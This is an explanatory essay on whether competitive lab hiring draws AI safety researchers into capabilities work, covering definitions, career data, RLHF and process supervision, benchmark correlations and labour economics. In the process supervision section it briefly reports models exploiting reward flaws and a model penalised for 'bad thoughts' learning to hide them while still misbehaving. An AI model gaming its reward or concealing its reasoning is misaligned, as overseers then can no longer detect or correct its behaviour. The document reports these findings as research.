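# Whether competitive hiring pulls researchers from AI safety work into capabilities work

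## What the question asks and how it could be answered

AI safety work is research or engineering whose main aim is to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people who do it could also work on making AI systems more powerful, and the companies that build those systems compete hard for staff. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described leading developers offering enormous pay, prestigious titles and vast computing resources to a small pool of researchers, and then struggling to keep them. Some people fear that this competition moves researchers from making AI safer to making it more capable. Whether that happens depends on who moves, in which direction, and what they would have done otherwise, and very little of this is on public record.

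Safety researchers work for several kinds of employer. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders in summer 2024, and pointed readers to safety, governance and security jobs at such companies. Anthropic is also a safety-focused lab, meaning an AI company that gives safety as its reason for existing. Safety nonprofits, such as METR, which measures what AI models can do unaided, work independently and sell no frontier model. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models for the state. Universities train researchers and do research, though Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that the labs are drawing away both professors and students.

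Safety fellowships are funded programmes, lasting weeks or months, that prepare people for these jobs. At MATS, one of the best known, fellows do research for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 round, and MATS made roughly 120 offers.

### Where safety work stops

Counting the people who leave AI safety requires a definition of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) say that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This test is practical because one can often learn a project's aim long before anyone knows whether the project worked. But it leaves open which harms count. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and they object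 that safety researchers often reserve the term "AI safety" for work on catastrophes from future systems. The choice of harms affects the count, because a researcher who moves from testing models for knowledge of biological weapons to working on privacy stays in safety under their definition but leaves it under the narrower one.

Clear examples of safety work include testing whether a chatbot will give usable instructions for making a dangerous chemical and studying a model's internal computations to detect deception that would not show in its answers. Alignment is the part of safety work that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend.

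The main aim of capabilities work is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Examples include finding a way to train a large model with half the computing power and building simulated environments in which a model learns to write software. Product work means building and improving the services a company sells. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, examined the labs' hiring pages in March 2026 and found five open posts at Anthropic for improving Claude Code, its programming tool, and ten at OpenAI for the competing Codex.

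Some research fits the description of both safety and capabilities work, and one of the 11 anonymous experts in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* thought the distinction too fuzzy to guide most decisions. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes judging a piece of safety research by whether it improved the balance between safety and capabilities. That test suits a paper but is hard to apply to a career. The easiest method is to go by the name of a researcher's team, but *Safetywashing* (2024) argues that people tend to label whatever comes from a safety team, or from a famous safety researcher, as safety research by default. A count by team name would miss a researcher whose team kept its name while its work changed.

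### Three separate claims

The fear of a drain bundles together claims that can be true or false independently of one another.

The most familiar proposed mechanism is that pay, prestige and headcount draw safety researchers into capabilities jobs. Headcount matters because researchers looking for work will mostly find whichever kind of job is most common. The draw can also be gradual. One expert consulted by 80,000 Hours described the inertia of a comfortable capabilities role, where a person gets regular promotions but never gets round to the core safety problems. Another warned of value drift, in which somebody joins a lab to learn, befriends its researchers, and comes to think the risks are overblown without hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start.

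Records of individual careers would support this claim if they showed more researchers leaving safety for capabilities work where the gap in pay or openings was wider. The claim would be doubtful if departures stayed level as the gap grew, or if most of those who left took other safety jobs. If equal numbers moved from capabilities to safety, the claim could still be true, but it would matter much less.

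A company can also move researchers out of safety without any outside offer. The reassignment claim is that companies hire people for safety and later put them on product or capabilities work. One could test this by comparing what people were hired to do with what they do a year or two later. News that a lab has closed a safety team is weaker evidence than it looks, because the company often moves the team's members to other teams, where they may continue the same research. If they do, that counts against the claim, as would about as many internal transfers into safety work as out of it.

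Another possibility is that safety experience serves mainly as a credential for capabilities jobs. Supporting this claim would take evidence both that capabilities recruiters prefer applicants with a safety background to equally skilled applicants without one, and that most people with that background use it to get capabilities jobs. The comparison must be between equally skilled applicants because recruiters may simply be paying for engineering skill that a person acquired in a safety job. The second kind of evidence is needed because a few people using a fellowship to get a capabilities job would not show that fellowships mainly serve that purpose. If most former fellows were still in safety work years later, that would be evidence against the claim, even if some had moved to capabilities.

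Capabilities jobs can also qualify people for safety work. 80,000 Hours points out that many of the available ways to learn enough about AI to contribute to safety involve jobs that advance capabilities. Someone recorded in a capabilities job at one point in time may therefore be on the way into safety work.

### Pull and push

A safety researcher may resign because a better offer attracted them (pull) or because they were dissatisfied with their current employer (push). A better offer could include more money, more computing power, or more say over what a company builds. Competitive hiring explains only pull. If people leave because they have lost faith in a company, higher pay for safety staff will not keep them.

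In some recent resignations, concerns about safety clearly pushed researchers to leave. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 and criticised it for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025), but he stayed in safety work by joining Anthropic. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over concerns that AI could cause human extinction. Other departures are harder to interpret. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote when he left in February 2026 that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but Entrepreneur's *Researchers Leave OpenAI, Anthropic With Dire Warnings* (2026) noted that he gave no specific reason for leaving.

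Changing employers is also different from changing the kind of work one does. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo went from policy research at OpenAI to founding the AI Futures Project. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* offers both as examples to current lab employees. Neither move counts as a loss to capabilities work. Conversely, a researcher can move from safety to capabilities work without changing employers. Such a move may be a pull, when a capabilities team offers promotion, or a push, when management gives a safety project too little computing power. It may also be neither, when a manager reassigns the researcher.

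Lilian Weng's career shows how hard these categories can be to apply. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), her posts at OpenAI included head of safety systems and vice-president of research and safety before she left in November 2024. She co-founded a start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, and in the summer of 2026 announced that she was leaving it, saying that the job had begun to harm her health and that she would prefer a narrower role. Days later, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to improve later generations of AI. The reason she gave is a push, but OpenAI's offer may also have been a pull. The new job sounds like capabilities work, though an outsider can't be sure without knowing what she does there.

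### An invented year

Even with perfect records, "safety is losing people" can mean several things. Suppose a field has 100 safety researchers and 400 capabilities researchers. In one year, 10 people move from safety to capabilities, 6 move the other way, and 20 newcomers join safety. Assume that nobody retires and, for now, that no newcomers join capabilities.

The gross loss rate is the share of safety researchers who leave for capabilities work, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The net flow is the number who move from safety to capabilities minus the number who move back, or 10 − 6 = 4. Safety ends the year with 100 − 10 + 6 + 20 = 116 people and capabilities with 400 + 10 − 6 = 404. In the last two rows of the table, capabilities teams recruit newcomers too.

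| Invented example | Safety | Capabilities | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the year | 100 | 400 | 20.0% |
| After the moves in both directions | 96 | 404 | 19.2% |
| After 20 newcomers join safety | 116 | 404 | 22.3% |
| The same, if 60 newcomers join capabilities | 116 | 464 | 20.0% |
| The same, if 100 newcomers join capabilities | 116 | 504 | 18.7% |

So safety loses a tenth of its people to capabilities work, more than it gains from it, and still grows by 16%. Whether it also grows relative to capabilities depends on how many newcomers the capabilities teams recruit, which is separate from defections. If they recruit 60, safety's share stays the same, and if they recruit more, it falls.

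The sizes of the two groups matter as well. The 6 people who moved into safety were 1.5% of the capabilities researchers, while the 10 who left safety for capabilities were 10% of the safety researchers. If both groups had moved at the same rate of 2.5%, safety would have lost two or three people and gained ten. The smaller field should gain people when the rates are equal, so even a net loss of four points to a strong lean towards capabilities.

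None of these figures measures the effect of the hiring offers, which depends on what would have happened without them. Suppose that 3 of the 10 leavers would have gone to capabilities work anyway, and that 5 of the 20 newcomers chose safety only because they saw it as a route to a well-paid lab job. Without the offers, safety would have ended the year with 100 − 3 + 6 + 15 = 118 people instead of the actual 116. Competitive hiring would then have left the field two researchers smaller than it would otherwise have been, even though ten left. Other assumptions give different results, including a net gain.

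Headcounts also don't account for differences between researchers. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS concluded that a lack of senior researchers who can supervise juniors holds safety organisations back. If ten team leaders left and twenty trainees arrived, the headcount would rise by ten, but the field might be weaker.

### Why good data are scarce

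Finding the real numbers would require knowing what each person worked on each year. Job titles seldom help. According to Anthropic's *Join the team* page in 2025, research and engineering hires all share the title "Member of Technical Staff", so someone there could move from alignment to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, without changing their public profile.

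Large career databases have the same problem. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) used about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 and identified about 1.2 million AI workers by searching for keywords in job titles and descriptions. It linked two firms if one had hired at least one AI worker from the other within five years. This method suits a study of how know-how spreads between companies, which is also the subject of *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026). But a general list of AI skills does not separate safety staff from capabilities staff, and a network of moves between firms omits moves within a firm. Companies rarely announce internal transfers, so these usually become public only when a whole team closes or a former employee talks.

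Job advertisements give more detail about the work, but they describe vacancies rather than staff. Denain and Hutcheson caution that a team with 20 open roles may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and that a single listing may lead to ten hires or to none. The descriptions can also mislead. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* recounts that 80,000 Hours, after a complaint about lab posts on its job board, took down a listing for a software engineering role on a "human data" team because the role looked potentially more capabilities-focused than originally advertised.

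The remaining option is to ask people directly, but their jobs do not always fit a survey's categories. In a 2024 survey by MATS, one former fellow who ticked "capabilities" gave the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". The larger problem is that these surveys tend to reach people who stayed in safety work, since those who left have little reason to fill in a safety programme's questionnaire. MATS described its 2025 alumni survey as opt-in and heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

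## Research that advances both safety and capabilities

Researchers have defended reinforcement learning from human feedback and process supervision on safety grounds, but both techniques also made language models more capable or more useful. Someone counting researchers could therefore classify the people who developed these techniques as safety researchers, capabilities researchers, or people who moved from one field to the other.

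### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

After pretraining, a language model predicts how a text is likely to continue. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements to make the model's answers closer to what people want.

Developers usually begin by training the model on example answers that people have written. The model then produces several answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer. From many such choices the developers train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. In the standard version, the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers predict how often people will prefer A:

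P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other is 50%, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%. In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model therefore allows a limited number of human judgements to guide training on far more answers than people could read.

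Alignment research contributed much to the method. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to train it to act in ways that people rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people cannot always judge the consequences of an action and a system might behave well only until it could do serious harm. But most machine learning researchers he talked to at the time thought learning from expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in how it might fail. Christiano wanted to get the basic method working so that people would study its failures and work on fixes.

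In 2018 his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI to apply the method to language models. Some of its members later began putting the results into production, and this effort, which Ryan Lowe came to lead, became a separate team. It is unclear whether those members had left safety work, because they were applying the method they had developed as alignment researchers, for the same employer, and the main change was in the purpose.

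ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought RLHF to a mass market. A few weeks later Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where the comments include the main criticism and his replies. One commenter argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models. The commenter thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as roughly $10 billion of extra investment.

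Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to revenue at that point and that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He attributed ChatGPT's success to its conversational format, its easy access, and the fact that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had already become. The commenter doubted that example dialogues could have replaced RLHF, because they are hard to produce and give developers less control over what a chatbot says.

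Two OpenAI models from 2022 allow a partial test of the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano considered the difference real but modest. Other commenters pointed out that the newer model might also have had different pretraining data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. It is also unclear what counts as RLHF, because some people use the term for any training on human ratings, which would include the older model.

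Christiano and the commenter disagreed less about the size of the effect than their opening positions suggest. The commenter put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added 2–5% to it. He guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks. The commenter thought the extra money would speed up progress more than ordinary AI investment, perhaps by a factor of three to five. These are guesses by well-informed people, and nobody has measured the effect.

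Another objection was that Christiano's work achieved nothing if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and was to blame for the capabilities it produced if they would not have. Christiano answered that developing something sooner or in a different way matters even if someone else would have developed it eventually, and that one has to weigh the harm against the benefit, not merely show that there was some harm.

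He considered work on RLHF to be alignment research only if there was an argument that it addresses an important failure, for instance by helping people train models on questions whose answers they cannot easily judge. By that standard, an engineer who uses RLHF to make a chatbot's tone more pleasant is doing product work, even if a colleague uses the same code for safety work.

### Process supervision

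When a model solves a mathematics problem step by step, its developers can reward it for the final answer, which is called outcome supervision, or for each step, which is called process supervision. Outcome supervision takes little effort when a computer can check the answer. But a model sometimes reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and outcome supervision rewards that too.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, compared the two methods using models based on GPT-4. People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. This produced a training set of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers used it to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct, and they multiplied these probabilities to score a whole solution. Three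 steps at 0.9 each give a score of about 0.73, but if one of them drops to 0.2, the score falls to about 0.16. For each test problem, a separate model wrote many solutions, and the researchers chose the one with the highest score.

A reward model trained on grades for each step of a solution picked correct solutions to 78% of 500 difficult problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a model trained on final answers. These results are now dated, but at the time they were strong evidence that grading steps improved performance.

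Lightman and colleagues also favored process supervision for safety reasons. A model that earns rewards only for outcomes may learn to exploit flaws in the reward, whereas process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse and tends to make that reasoning easier to read. Safer methods sometimes reduce a model's performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. Process supervision raised performance, so the researchers described its alignment tax as negative and hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it.

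The experiments tested only half of this argument. They all measured mathematical accuracy. The researchers deliberately did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they could not observe whether training on graded steps makes a model less likely to exploit its reward. They did cite earlier work in which process supervision reduced the number of right answers reached by wrong reasoning, which is modest evidence for the safety benefit.

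Process supervision has been presented as an advance in both alignment and capabilities. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), described a gain in performance alongside an "important alignment benefit". In December 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* listed the method among ways to enhance a model's capabilities and reported an improvement of about 8% over outcome supervision.

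How much process supervision contributed to later reasoning models is uncertain. Hunter Lightman, the paper's first author, went on to work on o1, the first model in OpenAI's reasoning series, introduced in 2024. In an October 2024 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team*, he recalled a model trained with the new method scoring higher on mathematics tests than "any of our bespoke systems". Those systems may have included process supervision, in which case the new method outperformed it, though it may also have drawn on it. His colleague Ilge Akkaya said only that o1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and the interviewers acknowledged that the team could reveal little about how the model worked.

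Lightman told Sequoia that he had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics. OpenAI described his focus as reasoning and reliability when it announced his 2023 talk, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*. This evidence suggests that he had been pursuing much the same goal throughout, and that the paper's alignment argument described one benefit of the work. Someone who classified him by his publications, however, might record him as a safety researcher who moved to capabilities.

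The safety argument about training a model's reasoning has changed since 2023. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had not directly optimised the written reasoning of these two models. Its researchers had found that a model penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. Marking an algebra step as wrong differs from penalising a bad intention, but both train the model on the content of its reasoning. An engineer could therefore cite OpenAI's 2023 safety rationale for grading reasoning steps or its 2025 rationale for leaving the reasoning alone.

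### Measuring the overlap

Researchers can check whether scores on safety tests simply rise as models become more capable, instead of arguing over each technique. Richard Ren and colleagues did this in *Safetywashing*, using models available in 2024 or earlier. They took 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of abilities such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. A model's capabilities score is its weighted total. Among the 26 chat models, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results.

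Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models by their results on each safety benchmark and compared each ranking with the ranking by capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the researchers treated anything below 40% as low. In the table, a higher result on a benchmark always means a safer model.

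| Benchmark | What a good result means | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts correctly; used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike across age, gender and race | 33.2% |
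| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with general capabilities. A company could improve its results on these by training a larger model and then present the improvement as progress on safety. The correlation could also depend on the formula used. For calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one common measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and another had 20.1%.

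*Safetywashing* also criticizes researchers for using the term "scalable oversight" to describe process supervision, which gives models step-by-step feedback, and improvements in mathematics. The term refers to supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. The paper recommends that safety researchers concentrate on problems that will persist or get worse as models grow.

These correlations describe tests, though, and provide little evidence about individual researchers. Larger models do better on TruthfulQA, but this may only mean that truthfulness would have improved without the researchers who worked on it. It does not show that their work made models more capable. A low correlation also does not prove that a benchmark measures something important, as the study notes.

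More recent work makes it even harder to place research on a single scale. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools. The median correlation between the benchmarks was only 0.22 (22% on the scale above), too low for the researchers to infer that they measured a common quality called safety. In an exploratory analysis, resistance to malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data tended to rise with capability, while refusal of harmful tasks, as measured by the AgentHarm test, tended to fall. The AgentHarm pattern reversed when the researchers excluded Meta's models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those for the same capability ranked models consistently, while those for the same safety concept often did not. The researchers do not blame poor design, since a concept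 such as bias may have several distinct parts. But without agreement on how to score safety, nobody can say in general how much of a researcher's output advanced safety and how much advanced capabilities.

### Mixed aims in job advertisements

Companies also combine the two aims in job advertisements. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* role is in its Safety Systems group, and the team's stated goal includes building "safer, more capable base models". The work includes finding out when unsafe behaviour first emerges during training, selecting training data that reduces later risks, and designing models that are easier to control. OpenAI suggests that applicants have experience in developing or scaling pretraining systems, which a capabilities team would also want. Some former safety trainees have joined pretraining teams, but that alone therefore does not show that they gave up safety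 work.

OpenAI's job post for *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning* is headed "RL Capabilities" (RL is reinforcement learning). The company credits this team with o1 and its successor o3, yet it tells applicants that they will advance "AI alignment and capabilities". Both posts advertise the same salary range. The wording is weak evidence of what people on the team do, because a company has reason to make a post appeal both to applicants who care about safety and to those who don't.

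### Does safety research at labs mainly serve products?

Companies want models that follow instructions, make fewer factual errors and avoid embarrassing their owners, and sceptics argue that much of what labs call alignment delivers this. *Safetywashing* describes a version of the argument called "business alignment", in which researchers reduce human values to people's preferences, and then to preferences about commercial tasks such as writing code or summarising documents. The paper lists this among intuitive arguments that one should not trust without data, but its own data give this one some support, since scores on the alignment benchmarks it tested rose with capability. If the sceptics are right, a researcher on a safety team can spend years doing product work.

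The usual reply is that a safety method is of little use unless it works on capable models that people deploy. Lightman and colleagues made part of this case, warning that pressure to release the most capable model discourages developers from using methods that reduce performance. Christiano argued that if the field avoided every problem whose solution might make AI useful, it could end up doing no engineering and would have little chance to test its ideas on real systems. He also expected most effective safety work to happen once models were much closer to posing a serious risk, because researchers could then observe dangerous behaviour rather than speculate about it.

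The reply is partly persuasive, since a method that helps sell a product can still be useful for safety. But a company has a reason to develop a profitable method even if it employs no one who cares about safety, and Christiano himself thought that others would increasingly have adopted RLHF anyway. Safety researchers probably add the most where commercial incentives are weak. So a company that moves its alignment staff from an unprofitable problem to a profitable one may reduce the total amount of safety work, even though the number of safety staff stays the same.

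### Three rules applied to one job

A job can be classified as safety or capabilities work in at least three ways: by the team, by the stated aim, or by the effect of the work. OpenAI's reasoning post shows that these methods can give very different answers.

| Rule | Evidence about the reasoning post | Label |
|---|---|---|
| By team | OpenAI lists it under "RL Capabilities" | Capabilities |
| By stated aim | OpenAI names both alignment and capabilities, without ranking them | Both, or undecided |
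| By effect | o1 improved on earlier models in mathematics and coding; its written reasoning may also help people detect misbehaviour | Probably capabilities, with some benefit to safety |

Team names are easy to check but can mislead. Classifying work by its aim fits the definition of safety work, but fails where an employer gives two aims or an employee's aim differs from the employer's. The work's effect arguably matters most, but it may take years to appear, and people may still disagree about it, as they do about RLHF. Classification also depends on what each person does. Someone on the reasoning team who spent their time checking whether the model's written reasoning was honest could be doing safety work even if the team is classed as capabilities.

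Whether safety work loses researchers overall can depend on the counting rule. In the invented year described earlier, 10 people moved from safety to capabilities and 6 moved the other way. Suppose that 4 of the 10 took jobs like this one in order to work on alignment. Safety has a net loss of 4 people if we count by team, but no net loss if we count by the aims of the people who moved, because only 6 then count as having left.

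## What economic theory and similar labour markets suggest

Economists have theories about how people choose between a job they value and one that pays more. These theories predict when higher pay would draw researchers out of safety work and which researchers would leave. Another theory predicts when staff will drift into different work without an outside offer. None of these theories was developed for AI, but economists have tested related ideas on biologists, AI professors and credit-rating analysts.

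### How large a pay gap it takes

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observed that disagreeable jobs have to pay more than others, and that people accept less pay for work that brings them honour. Economists call this difference in pay a compensating differential. Sherwin Rosen set out the modern version in *The Theory of Equalizing Differences* (1986), in which the differential depends on the marginal worker, who is almost indifferent between the two jobs. An employer that needs only a few people for the more attractive job can hire those who value it most, and pay them much less. To hire more, it must raise pay enough to attract people who value the job less.

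Safety researchers may earn less than they could elsewhere and stay because the work is worth the difference to them, so a pay gap is not evidence that they are leaving.

Suppose a researcher values doing safety work instead of capabilities work at v dollars a year, and a capabilities job would pay her g dollars a year more. She stays if g is less than v and leaves if g is more. If researchers' values are spread evenly from 0 to $400,000, the share who leave is g divided by $400,000, so a quarter leave when the pay gap is $100,000 and half leave when it is $200,000. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on assuming an even spread. The last column of the table assumes instead that half the researchers have values spread evenly from 0 to $100,000, while the other half would turn down even $1 million.

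| Extra pay in capabilities work | Share who leave, values even from 0 to $400,000 | Share who leave, half with low values and half committed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| $50,000 | 12.5% | 25% |
| $100,000 | 25% | 50% |
| $200,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $300,000 | 75% | 50% |

In the divided field, a pay gap of $100,000 draws away as many safety researchers as a gap of $300,000. We could therefore know the exact pay gap and still not know how many people leave because of it.

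The example also assumes that nobody in safety would prefer capabilities work at equal pay. If values ran from −$100,000 to $300,000, a quarter of researchers would leave even with no pay gap. The example further assumes that everyone can get the better-paid job. If only 40% could, a gap of $100,000 would move 10% of researchers in the evenly spread field rather than 25%.

A less obvious assumption is that the gap is new. If capabilities work had paid $100,000 more for years, most people who valued safety work at less than that would never have entered the field. Those already in it would value it at between $100,000 and $400,000, and none of them would leave while the gap stayed the same. Safety work would still lose the people who never joined, but records of departures would not show that loss. If the gap then doubled to $200,000, a third of the existing staff would leave.

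Scott Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, looked for this kind of sacrifice among postdoctoral biologists. Some employers let their scientists publish and take part in the wider scientific community, while others restrict this. Comparing the salaries of different biologists would be misleading, because the most able tend to get offers that are better in every respect. For example, one biologist might be offered $110,000 by a company that forbids publishing and $100,000 by one that allows it, and choose to publish. A less sought-after biologist might be offered $80,000 and $70,000 by the same two kinds of company, and choose the higher salary. Publishing would cost either of them $10,000, yet the one who publishes earns $20,000 more than the one who doesn't.

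Stern avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same scientist, since many scientists receive several before accepting one. Offers with more scientific freedom paid less. This held when he left out university jobs, but the result depended on comparing offers to the same person. In his 1999 working paper, he estimated the pay discount at about 25%.

This is good evidence that scientists will give up pay for a feature of the work. It is weaker evidence about AI safety, because publishing also builds a scientist's own reputation and may raise later earnings. It also shows how much less employers offered for jobs with more freedom, but not how many scientists would have switched if that pay gap had doubled.

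How much safety researchers value their work depends largely on what they believe about AI. Someone who thinks it could kill everyone may refuse to work on capabilities at any realistic salary. If she later decides the danger is exaggerated, she may see little reason to accept even a small pay cut. So the divided field in the table may be closer to reality than the even spread, though nobody has measured it. Strong beliefs can also be a reason to leave. A worried researcher might take a better-paid capabilities job and donate the difference to safety organisations, or join a capabilities team to try to make it more careful.

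### Which researchers leave

*Some Thoughts on the Distribution of Earnings* (Andrew Roy, 1951) considers how ability affects people's choice of occupation. Roy imagined a community in which everyone either hunts rabbits or fishes for trout. Rabbits are easy to catch, so good and bad hunters earn similar amounts, while trout are hard to catch, so skill makes a large difference to earnings. Each person chooses the trade in which they would earn more. If people who are good at one trade are usually good at the other, the most able people will tend to fish, because fishing rewards ability more.

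George Borjas applied the model to migration in *Self-Selection and the Earnings of Immigrants* (1987) and derived a condition for when the people who move are better than average at what they leave. Applied to safety researchers, and with earnings standing in for skill, it is:

ρ > σ(safety) / σ(capabilities)

Here ρ is the correlation between the logarithms of what people could earn in the two kinds of work, and each σ is the standard deviation of log potential earnings in one of them. The condition assumes that log potential earnings are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is twice as large in capabilities work, the ratio is 0.5, and the people who leave will be better than average at safety work whenever the correlation is above 0.5. Since both kinds of work use much the same engineering and research skills, a high correlation is plausible.

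In the earlier pay example, the extra pay needed to draw 100 researchers away from safety work is spread evenly from $0 to $400,000. If the same spread holds within each group, and capabilities teams offer an extra $300,000 to each of the 20 most sought-after researchers and $50,000 to each of the other 80, the average gap is still $100,000 and 25 people still leave. But 15 of them come from the 20 most sought-after and only 10 from the other 80, so safety work loses three-quarters of its most sought-after researchers.

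Pay in the wider AI labour market rises steeply at the top. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to American employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. In 2015 dollars, the top 1% of earners in industry made about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021. Pay for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000 over the same period. The gap at the top grew about fivefold, to roughly $1.5 million. Gaps in average pay were far smaller. Between 2011 and 2021, men averaged about $158,000 in industry and $93,000 in universities.

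As this happened, the share of university researchers moving to industry each year also rose, from 2.2% to 3.4% between the 2010s and the early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. Akcigit and colleagues compared the movers with similar researchers who had changed universities, and found that moving to industry brought 63% higher earnings. Among scientists in all fields, the premium was 23%.

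Researchers may have moved to large firms for access to computing power as well as for pay. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which made large datasets and computing power more valuable. After that year, the yearly rate at which young researchers moved to large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for other firms stayed flat.

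More than 96% of the academics stayed in universities each year, so these figures don't suggest that high pay empties a field quickly, although small annual losses add up. About 30% of those who left for industry did not stay there for the next five years. The sample also includes doctoral students with university jobs, so some of the moves were probably graduates starting their careers.

Employers also try to hire people whose ability they can see. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026), a discussion paper that has not been peer reviewed, uses decisions at a leading AI conference that publishes referees' scores for every submission. Among about 18,000 people who first submitted papers between 2017 and 2020, it compares accepted authors with rejected authors of similar background whose papers had similar scores. Acceptance raised the probability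 of moving to one of six large technology firms within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points.

The effect was largest for students and postdocs. If safety papers attract recruiters in the same way, a safety programme could lose some of its most promising people before they had settled into the field. Among students, acceptance made men more likely to join the large firms but not to get tenure-track university posts, while the opposite was true for women. This could be because the students wanted different jobs or because of whom the firms tried to recruit.

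A senior researcher's departure can also affect the people who stay. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn profiles for AI professors at North American universities who had joined or founded companies. They found 211 between 2004 and 2018, with one in 2004 and 40 in each of 2017 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs at companies and 62 founded start-ups, and 70 of the 211 also kept a university post. The search found about 71% of AI professors at the four universities where they checked its coverage.

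Gofman and Jin compared universities that had lost more of their AI professors with those that had lost fewer. Where departures of tenured professors were one standard deviation higher four to six years before students graduated, nearly 5% fewer of those students founded AI companies, and the companies raised about 20% less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect, perhaps because those students had already had time to learn from the professors. Gofman and Jin did not find that universities with more departures attracted weaker doctoral students.

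This fits MATS's finding that safety organisations lack senior people who can supervise juniors. The harm from losing one such person might take years to appear. However, founding a company is a poor measure of what a safety trainee learns, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to safety training.

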